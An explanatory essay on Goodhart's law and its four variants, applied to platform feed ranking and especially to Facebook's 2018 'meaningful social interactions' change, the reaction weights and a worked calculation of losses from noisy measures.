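# Four Kinds of Goodhart Failure in Platform Measures of Wellbeing and Meaning

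## What is Goodhart's law, and what are its four variants?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number which reliably tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the number to guide their decisions. It comes from monetary economics, and people have since applied it to exam results, police statistics, factory quotas and, more recently, social media platforms. Platform companies say they want to connect people or make time online worthwhile, but they cannot observe those things directly across billions of users. They can observe clicks, comments, minutes of viewing and answers to short surveys, so they combine these into a number, treat a rise in it as progress, and change their products to raise it further. The goal is what a company says it wants for people, such as wellbeing, connection or a sense of meaning. The measure is the number it uses in place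 of the goal.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he formulated the law. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the rapid inflation of 1973 and 1974 obviously caused some of the damage. But Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry, which a blog about central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had adopted as targets. In July 1975, at a conference in Sydney, he turned this into a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank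 of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper on Britain's monetary management as the first to mention the law.

Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observations and no deeper analysis, and he did not expect anyone to use it seriously, but social scientists did. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American social scientist Donald Campbell had arrived at a similar law, apparently earlier. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process they wanted to monitor. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell was concerned with people who exploit an indicator, whereas Goodhart was concerned with statistical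 inferences that fail when the rules change. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities who set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore others' manipulation of the figure.

None of these formulations explains why the relationship collapses, which can happen in several ways. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished four of them in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. He and the policy researcher David Manheim then described the four more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant 2018), which begins with a small model.

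### The model

A system can be in any of a set of states, written s. A regulator, such as a government, a teacher or a company, wants the system to be in a good state. The function G(s) scores how well each state serves the regulator's true goal. The regulator does not know G(s), only the measure M(s). It uses M(s) in the simplest way, by picking a threshold c and admitting only the states for which M(s) ≥ c.

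Suppose a basketball coach wants skilled players but can only judge candidates by height. The candidates are the states, skill is G and height is M. If he rejects everyone under 6′6″, then c is 6′6″, and the higher he sets c, the more he relies on the link between height and skill. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when this kind of pressure makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. The same dynamics arise without a hard threshold, when a regulator merely favours high-scoring states.

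### Regressional Goodhart

In the regressional variant the measure is simply noisy. The model is

M = G + X,

where X is a random error that follows a normal distribution. A state with a high M probably has a high G, but it probably had a lucky X as well, so a regulator that admits only high values of M selects for luck along with merit. Suppose that G and X are independent, average zero and vary equally widely. A state that scores 10 then owes, on average, 5 of those points to G and 5 to X. The error need not lean in either direction for this to happen. A measure that is right on average will still overrate the states at the top.

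Height helps in basketball, but when Garrabrant wrote, the best player was 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably have played worse. Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four variants, because the option that scores highest is still the best bet, even though it tends to do less well than its score suggests. It is also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the measure and the goal differ at all.

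### Extremal Goodhart

Regressional losses grow smoothly, so G still rises with M, but by less. In the extremal variant, the relationship between M and G breaks down at values of M beyond the range where that relationship was observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8′11″. A coach extrapolating from ordinary players would have expected him to excel, but he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

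Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two. In the first, *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that fits only the region it has seen. They write M = G(s) + G′(s), where the second term stands for whatever the simplification left out. In an invented example, the true relationship is G = M − M²/100. For values of M up to 10, the straight line G = M is never wrong by more than 1, and an analyst with data from that range would hardly notice the curve. At M = 50, G has reached its peak and the line is wrong by 25. At M = 100, the line predicts a G of 100, but the true value is zero.

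In a *change of regime* the world does differ from one region to the next. The model has a joint at some value a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

A regulator can learn the relationship below a perfectly and still know nothing about what happens above a. The paper's examples come from the weather. Wind speed changes with height differently inside the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it, and a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Wadlow's height seems to belong here too, since it came from a pituitary disorder rather than ordinary growth.

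Garrabrant gives a geometrical example of a cloud of points in which M and G tend to rise together, but no point can lie outside a large circle around the centre. With a modest number of points, the one with the highest M will usually have a high G as well. With an enormous number, the one with the highest M will lie at the far edge of the circle, where G is merely average. The correlation among ordinary points is as strong as before, but at the edge the circle determines which point has the highest M. Without the circle, an ordinary bell-shaped cloud still shows the regressional effect but not the extremal one, which is why Garrabrant counts them separately.

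### Causal Goodhart

In the causal variant, the regulator acts to change the measure, rather than only choosing among existing states as in the previous variants. If M is correlated with G but doesn't cause it, raising M in a way that bypasses G will leave G unchanged. Garrabrant's example swaps the roles of height and skill, so that height is the goal and skill the measure. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and starts to practise basketball, which improves their skill but doesn't make them taller.

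There are three sub-types, according to what the regulator changes.

In a *shared cause* intervention, a third variable X drives both M and G, and the regulator sets X as high as it can. M and G may well both improve, but because X no longer varies, only error now connects them. Further steering by M will achieve less than the first round did, or do harm. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils sit two tests with related scores. If the teacher drills everyone in general test-taking technique, the pupils may do better on both tests, but a high score on one becomes a weaker predictor of a high score on the other.

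In an *intermediary* intervention, G affects M through X, and the regulator changes X. For example, a child's infection causes a fever, which raises the thermometer reading. If a parent gives the child a drug that lowers the fever, the reading returns to normal while the infection continues, so the parent can no longer use the thermometer to track the infection.

In *metric manipulation*, a cruder variant, the regulator sets M directly and changes nothing else. The parent dips the thermometer in cold water or, in the paper's example, a teacher changes the grades in the book.

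The causal variant arises from intervention rather than selection. Selecting means choosing among things that already exist according to their score, while intervening means acting on the world to change the score. A coach who picks tall people out of a crowd is selecting, and will get some good players. A coach who hands out thick-soled shoes is intervening, and makes his players an inch taller without making them better. Garrabrant's proposed test is that causal Goodhart goes away if one only samples cases with a high M and does nothing to bring them about. He adds that competent people usually avoid naive versions of the mistake, and that most of the examples he can think of sound silly, like eating caviar to become rich. That may be true where the causal structure is obvious, but it is less reassuring where nobody has worked it out.

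Causal Goodhart can happen even to someone who understands the causes. A person who understands wind perfectly but builds many windmills in one place will slow the wind there and make the old wind map wrong. A regulator can also misunderstand the causes and avoid causal Goodhart, provided that it only selects. It may overlook a shared cause, an intermediate step, or an additional cause that feeds into the measure, as in M = G + X + error where nobody has thought of X. These mistakes make regressional or extremal Goodhart worse instead. School grades, which Manheim discusses, are an example of the overlooked additional cause. They depend on how much pupils have learned and also on how easy their classes were, so a college that admits by grades alone is selecting on more noise than it realizes.

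### Adversarial Goodhart

Now suppose the pupils in that example learn how the college chooses, and those who care more about admission than about learning sign up for the easy classes. Their choices mean the error in the measure is no longer random. This is the adversarial variant, in which agents whose goals differ from the regulator's change their behaviour to score well on the measure, so M comes to track their goals instead of G. In Garrabrant's basketball example, aspiring professionals might just lie about their height. He also thinks this variant is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. That fits the monetary case, where the banks that the targets were supposed to restrain could change their behaviour.

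Manheim and Garrabrant use *Campbell's law* as a technical term for one sub-type, which is narrower than Campbell's own general statement. In this narrow sense, the regulator offers no reward, but the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and selects among states beforehand. In the model, the regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, its goal plus an error, and the agent selects on M_A = G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by that same error. The product is large when the agent's goal and the error are both high, but also when both are strongly negative, so if X averages zero, selecting on the product does not help the agent by itself. The regulator then keeps only the states with a high M_R, which tend to have a high X. This removes the cases where the agent's goal and the error were both negative and leaves those where the agent's goal is high.

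In the *cobra effect*, the regulator offers a reward that changes the agent's goal to its old goal plus the regulator's metric, M_R. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead cobras to reduce the number of live ones, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the model's terms, breeding was an additional cause Y of the metric, which the authorities had assumed away, and the breeders increased it. An agent with such an incentive can also act on a shared cause or an intermediary, or manipulate the metric directly. In a milder, non-causal cobra effect, the rewarded agent only selects more strongly among existing options, which worsens the regressional or extremal problem.

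Agents therefore deliberately cause the other three kinds of divergence between M and G rather than adding a new one. This is one reason the variants so often occur together, and why it is debatable how cleanly anyone can separate them in practice.

### How a platform ranks a feed

A feed is the stream of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook or X, and a ranking system decides the order. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018) described Facebook's process as an inventory of available posts, signals about them, predictions from those signals, and a score for each post. Facebook (2021) put the inventory at more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average, for more than two billion people. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a version in which a lightweight program first cuts the candidates to about 500. Larger models then estimate how the person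 will respond to each one, and the system combines the estimates into a relevance score and sorts the posts by that score.

The models mostly predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, reshares and time spent. Some of this behaviour is deliberate, like pressing a button, and some is not, like lingering over a photograph. Meta, which owns Facebook, says its feed uses over 100 prediction models. Among other things, they estimate how likely someone is to comment on a post, share it, or say in a survey that it was "worth your time", and how likely they are to watch a video and for how long.

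X has made the last step, which combines the predictions into one score, unusually visible. On 13 August 2026 it published the working weights of its recommendation system, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's analysis of the code, the model predicts about sixty responses to each post, and the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Each weight applies to the probability that this viewer will respond in that way, not to the number of likes or replies the post already has. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, before the negative terms and later adjustments.

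People at the company choose the weights and keep revising them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, found that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 between August and December 2026. The weight on a like was 0.708 in December. A post can thus rise or fall in a feed even though neither the post nor the reader has changed.

### The platform as regulator

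The regulator here is the company, specifically the staff who choose what to predict and how much weight to give each prediction. M is the score, or any broader figure that managers track weekly and that is built from the same inputs. G is what the company says the feed is for. Meta says it aims to make Facebook valuable to people in the long term, beyond the moment they see a post, and concedes that no single prediction is "a perfect gauge" of value. This amounts to saying that M = G + X. Adding up a hundred imperfect predictions may shrink the error, but the sum is still a measure, and the company still selects by it.

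What counts as a state depends on the scale of analysis. Within a single feed, the states are the candidate posts, and the threshold c is the lowest score among the selected posts. On X, according to the same analysis of the code, the system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, and the viewer sees 35 of them. At this scale, ranking is pure selection, because the posts already exist and the system picks among them. Noise in the score and its behaviour at the extremes both matter, but causal Goodhart cannot arise.

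At the level of the whole platform, a state is what people post, how long they stay, whom they talk to and how they feel afterwards. The company intervenes whenever it changes the formula, adds a prompt to comment or sends another notification, because each of these alters what people do. Even if comments were associated with friendship before the change, the extra comments a prompt produces may not be. Many disagreements about whether a feature "worked" come from confusing this level with the selection of individual posts. Evidence that people value highly ranked posts more than others is relevant to selecting posts, but it does not establish that a feed full of such posts improves anyone's life.

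The other agents are the creators, meaning anyone who posts in order to be seen, including publishers and political parties. A publisher that looks through its existing stories and posts those likely to score well is an example of the narrow form of Campbell's law. If the company reveals that a certain kind of post will earn more reach, and creators start to manufacture such posts, the result is a cobra effect, with reach in place of the bounty. Meta evidently expects something like this, since it discloses less about the signals it uses to detect harmful posts, in its words "to guard against bad actors abusing our systems". For ordinary users, wellbeing is G and behaviour supplies M, but most of them don't know that their behaviour contributes to a measure.

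A platform is therefore vulnerable to all four variants at once, and they look alike on the company's own dashboard because M rises in each. When M rises but wellbeing does not, the company may have mistaken a chance result for a real improvement, pushed past the range where its data held, produced the signs of connection without the connection, or taught its creators to fake those signs.

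## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by "meaningful social interactions"?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by how much meaningful interaction they were likely to start between people. Outsiders can follow what happened next in unusual detail because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US regulators and Congress a large collection of internal notes and memos in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported on them first, followed by a consortium of 17 news organisations. The documents need careful reading, since an employee's note may record a measured result, a proposal or just an opinion. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that early coverage was naive about the role of posts on the company's internal network.

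### The public reason

On 11 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (post quoted in Fortune, 2018). In practice, this meant showing more posts from friends, family and groups, and fewer from publishers and businesses. In April, Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, described the aim as more "connecting with people" and less "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018).

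Zuckerberg gave wellbeing as the reason for the change. He said that contact with friends and family was associated with happiness and health, and that passively watching videos or reading articles might not be. He also presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some kinds of engagement to fall.

On 31 January, Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had already cut the time people spent on it by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. But Facebook (2018) attributed the cut to changes it had made in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, so the figure can't measure the effect of the ranking change he announced in January.

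Facebook also gave up less in revenue than in time spent on the site. In the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* transcript, David Wehner, the finance chief, said that passive video earned the company less per minute than other uses. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, added that people who were interacting with family and friends looked at more posts, which gave Facebook more chances to make money, but she said this was not the reason for the change. Wehner did report that the number of daily users in the US and Canada had fallen by 700,000, partly because of the quality changes.

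### The less public reason

Facebook did not mention another problem in the announcement. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares all declined through 2017. So did "original broadcast" posts, the staff's term for posts people write themselves, such as a paragraph and a photo when a dog dies. These had been declining for years despite Facebook's interventions. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

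Nobody at the company seems to have known what caused the decline. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied it and "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a different explanation, from an employee's May 2018 presentation. The employee suggested that because ranking hides posts from friends with whom a user shares no interests, users have little reason not to add more such friends. Friendship on Facebook then comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday", and people share less that is personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, though, a new ranking formula could only partly fix a problem that ranking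 had helped to create.

The two reasons for the change, engagement and wellbeing, were compatible. In an internal training video, an employee cited an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business case: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But the two reasons define success differently. A rise in comments is what someone worried about engagement wanted, while someone worried about wellbeing would treat it only as a clue and still have to ask whether the people who wrote and received the comments were better off.

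### A survey and a score

Facebook used the phrase "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, for two different measures.

When an analyst asked how Facebook would define success, Zuckerberg told investors it would count the interactions that people "report to us" as meaningful, including those off the platform, such as talking in person with a friend about a post. He called it a myth that Facebook designed the feed just to maximise time, likes or comments. He said the company had for years asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, and had designed its systems to match their answers. Now it would ask them about interactions instead.

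Until the leak, outsiders had to rely mostly on Facebook's public statements. Stray (2020) used them in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* to reconstruct the system as a survey measure plus a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions. He noted that Facebook had never published whether the survey measure itself improved.

Inside the company, MSI was a points system. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, written for CNN Business, describes a note of 21 December 2017 that explains how staff built it. They had decided in November to make meaningful interactions the goal of News Feed, and had a little over a month to work out how much a comment should count relative to a like. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than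 about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

Staff also looked at experiments in which Facebook had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. From these they predicted how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. So the points reflected both what people called meaningful and what got them to post more, which was the business problem. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the note also doesn't mention asking people about the words, pictures or videos they post, or about the comments they might leave on others' posts.

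In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point. A reaction (one of the emoji such as "love" or "angry"), a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP to an event also earned 30, but Metz reports 15. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for closeness, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

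A comment, share or message counted as "significant" if its text had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A share or message also counted if it included a photo or video. Under this rule, "You should be ashamed of yourself" was a significant comment but "Congratulations!" was not.

An invented example shows the possible effect of this ranking. A woman posts a photograph of her grandmother's ninetieth birthday, and her friends and relatives respond warmly. In a local group, a man complains about how his neighbours park, and a few members argue with him all evening. The table assumes that interactions between friends count in full and that short comments earn 15 points. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article by Merrill and Oremus (2021), reports that a single-character comment still had that value in 2020.

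| | Points each | Birthday: number | Birthday: points | Parking: number | Parking: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 ("love") | 100 | 12 ("angry") | 60 |
| Short comments | 15 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 330 | | 1,264 |
| After closeness factor | | × 1 | 330 | × 0.5 | 632 |

The argument scores nearly twice as much as the birthday, though it may have involved five people and the birthday pleased about a hundred. Even if everyone in the argument were a stranger, it would still score higher, at 379 points. The closeness factor favours friends and family, as Zuckerberg promised, but a long enough argument can outweigh it.

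The live feed ranking used predicted interactions rather than actual ones. The survey panel would presumably have rated the two posts very differently. It is unclear from the documents how much the panel's answers counted once the points were in place, but the points score was the measure staff could compute for every post and every test.

### What the company saw in 2018

The change worked by the company's own measures. According to memos that Hagey and Horwitz saw, tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and comments were declining more slowly. The number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than content from distant acquaintances.

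An internal research note from November 2019 covered all of 2018 and described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics". Metz reports that these included likes, comments, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The Journal, however, reported that time spent fell. Both accounts may be right if people spent longer in the feed but less time on video elsewhere in the app, or if the August tests measured an early dip. Neither article resolves the discrepancy.

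The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and thought that recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app, and that ranking public content was a better one. A year after Zuckerberg said that connecting people mattered more than maximising their time, the ranking team was evidently still judging MSI by how often people visited the app.

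In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly, and many said that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages, so it is hard to know how widespread this view was. Cameron and colleagues list a leaked document about surveying a 2018 "holdout", a group of users kept on an older version for comparison. If the summer surveys used that group, they would be much better evidence against the new ranking than general complaints about Facebook. People could find their close friends' posts more meaningful and still think the feed as a whole had got worse, because it also contained other posts that scored well. According to one memo, the emphasis on reshares and comments had outweighed the benefits of showing more from close friends.

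### BuzzFeed's complaint

Publishers expected to lose readers, and many did. The analytics firm Comscore found that traffic in the first half of 2018 was down from the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local community forums.

In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that the new ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or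 underperform", and that junk science, disturbing news and gross images were also doing well.

Peretti had an interest in getting his traffic back, but Facebook's own researchers checked his claim. A November 2018 memo by one of them, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. This is a correlation, and it concerns clicks rather than ranking, so it doesn't prove that the January change caused the pattern. But a publisher who noticed the pattern had a financial reason to provoke people, and the memo predicted that some would do so "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

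There is also some evidence from outside the company, in a 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021). The report found that articles on abortion, religion and guns rose after the change, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

### Political parties

In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers described what European political parties had told them. The social media team of one Polish party, which the report doesn't name, estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried not to make them, but "you use what works". Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to make their posts do better. The researchers had heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

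The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its attack posts. Neither the Journal nor CNN reports that anyone counted the party's posts before and after January 2018, though this would be easy to do. I put more weight on the number of parties in different countries that described the same incentive, several of which said it worried them.

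Figures from outside Facebook are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a firm that monitors digital risks, found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period starts before the ranking change, and the clashes would have made people angrier anyway. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, said political videos had started to do worse as early as mid-2017. He thought the word "healthy" was a cover for limiting conservative content.

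### Reshare chains

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists were focusing on reshares. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", in which the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

They later singled out a part of the ranking system called *downstream MSI*. Besides predicting how a viewer would respond to a post, the system predicted how many comments and shares the post would collect as it passed down a chain of reshares, and ranked it higher if the number was large. Suppose Ana has a 2% chance of resharing a post, and her reshare would draw 50 significant comments. In a simplified version of the calculation, this adds 0.02 × 50 × 30 = 30 points to the post's score in Ana's feed, as much as if she were certain to write a significant comment herself.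 The post rises in her feed because of how other people would respond to it, even though she may not want to see it.

In early tests, reducing this component for posts about civic matters and health helped to limit the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to go further. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad" with it, and Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to make people's time on the platform better for them, but a proposal to reduce false and divisive content now had to avoid materially lowering it.

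An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed a month-long trial in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the US. The trial would cover 4% of users, with 3% split between three test conditions and 1% as a control group. One condition would remove downstream MSI for all posts, because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in those countries. Another would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a reshare chain, and the third would demote posts two or more reshares from their origin. Staff liked these methods partly because nobody had to judge individual posts. They planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

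In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking, told the Journal that the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### The "angry" reaction

The clearest measured result comes from the emoji reactions Facebook added in 2016. From 2017 each one counted for five likes, on the theory that choosing an emotion took more effort than pressing "like" and so signalled a stronger impression. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus report that an employee asked early on whether this would favour controversial posts and lead to spam and abuse. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to press "angry" to express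 dislike, although that would have made Facebook show the person similar posts more often.

The company cut the weight of reactions slowly. In 2018 it lowered the value of every reaction to four likes. In 2019 its researchers found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, and toxic posts, and that political figures were "weaponizing" them. That April it began to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, but proposals to weight emotions differently failed, one at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

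In 2020, after further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. According to a document from that July, staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and comments of a single character, such as a full stop, which people had been using to push posts up the feed.

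After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus give the direction of these effects but not their size.

Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that the coverage had made too much of anger. All reactions had the same weight, and people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million, so "love" had about 25 times as much influence overall. The totals are right, and Facebook's formula did not simply prefer anger to affection. But the researchers were worried about where the angry clicks fell. A feed ranks posts one at a time, so a rare reaction concentrated on a small class of bad posts can lift those posts a great deal while making little difference to the rest. This would also explain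 why Facebook could drop it without losing any activity.

Changing the weights was not always enough. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a bad post by halving its score, which made no practical difference to a post with a score that high. Live video, which the company wanted people to adopt, could get a weight of up to 600. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped that weight at 60.

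### Facebook's defence

Facebook has never conceded that the 2018 change was a mistake. Its fullest reply appears in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021). A spokesperson said the change was meant to prioritise posts that inspire conversations between family and friends, and that research found this kind of engagement better for wellbeing than the alternative. The spokesperson also said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is surely true, but the company's data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news.

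Another spokesperson told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook already used likes, comments and shares. She said that significant research had led to it and that the company had tested it three times on a subset of users before launch. Some of what people blame on January 2018 may therefore have begun earlier, although Zuckerberg called MSI a "major change" when he announced it.

Backstrom defended the change more candidly, saying that any optimisation is going to get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find these and limit the damage. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, thought Facebook had sincerely hoped to bring people closer together. But he also thought the platform had grown too complex for anyone to foresee how the change might backfire.

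### What Facebook ranks by now

Meta still predicts how likely a person is to "meaningfully interact" with a post, and this is one of the predictions it uses most often. Its definition now covers some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing "and/or spending time viewing it", although in 2018 the phrase was meant to separate interaction from viewing. Meta also still uses predictions of how many more comments and shares a post will get if the viewer shares it. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's position.

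Meta's June 2026 description of the feed starts with the likelihood that someone will scroll past a post rather than engage with it, and also includes a person's intent to interact with their connections. Meta has partly shifted its attention to video from creators. MediaPost, a trade publication, reported in *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools* that Facebook had begun to demote unoriginal videos, and that Meta measured the success of this by views of original Reels, its short videos, and time spent watching them, both of which had doubled.

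Posts from friends are now a minority of what people see on Facebook. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) shows that they made up 20.2% of feed views in the United States between April and June, excluding advertisements. Posts from groups that people had joined made up 14.6%, and recommended posts from sources the viewer had no connection to made up 36.6%.

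## How much is lost because wellbeing measures are noisy?

Regressional Goodhart causes some loss even if nobody games a platform's measure and the company uses it only to choose among existing posts. The size of the loss depends mainly on how much of the variation in the measure comes from the goal.

### The size of the shortfall

Take the model M = G + X again, where G is how much good a post does its reader and X is the error. Let G and X be independent, and let both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Write V(G) and V(X) for their variances, a variance being the square of the standard deviation (SD). The variance of M is then V(G) + V(X), and the share of it that comes from the goal is

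r = V(G) / (V(G) + V(X)).

The expected goal of a post with score m is

E[G | M = m] = r·m.

This follows from splitting G into rM and a remainder, G − rM. The covariance of the remainder with M is V(G) − r(V(G) + V(X)), which is zero by the definition of r. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score, and the average G at a score of M is rM. When G and X have equal variance, r is 0.5, which is why a score of 10 in the earlier example corresponded to an average goal of 5.

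A feed shows only the posts near the top. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages about 2.7 SD above the mean, so a company that could rank posts by G would show posts averaging 2.7 on G. If it ranks them by M instead, and the noise has the same SD as G, the top 1% average 3.8 on M, measured in SDs of G. Multiplying by r gives an average of 1.9 on G. If the noise has twice the SD of G, the top 1% average 6.0 on M but only 1.2 on G.

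| SD of the noise (SD of G = 1) | r | Average score of the top 1% | Average goal of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.62 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 13.6 | 0.5 |

Further down the table, the scores rise as the posts get worse. The company gets a fraction r of the good it expected from the scores, and a fraction √r of the good it could have achieved with perfect knowledge. √r is also the correlation between M and G. When r is 0.2, the chosen posts do 20% of the good expected from their scores and 45% of the good that the best possible choice would have done.

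The average goal in the table never falls below zero, the average of the whole pool, and this holds for any independent noise, normal or otherwise. A post whose true goal is g passes a threshold c if its noise X is at least c − g. Posts with a larger g need less noise to pass, so their chance of passing is at least as high as that of posts with a smaller g. Independent noise can therefore reduce the gain from selection, but it can't make the posts that pass worse on average than the pool.

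The comparison here is with a random draw from the same posts, but users compare a feed with last year's. If a company switches from a measure with an r of 0.5 to one with an r of 0.2, the average goal value of the top 1% of posts falls from 1.9 to 1.2, and users who complain that the feed has got worse are right.

### Errors with heavy tails

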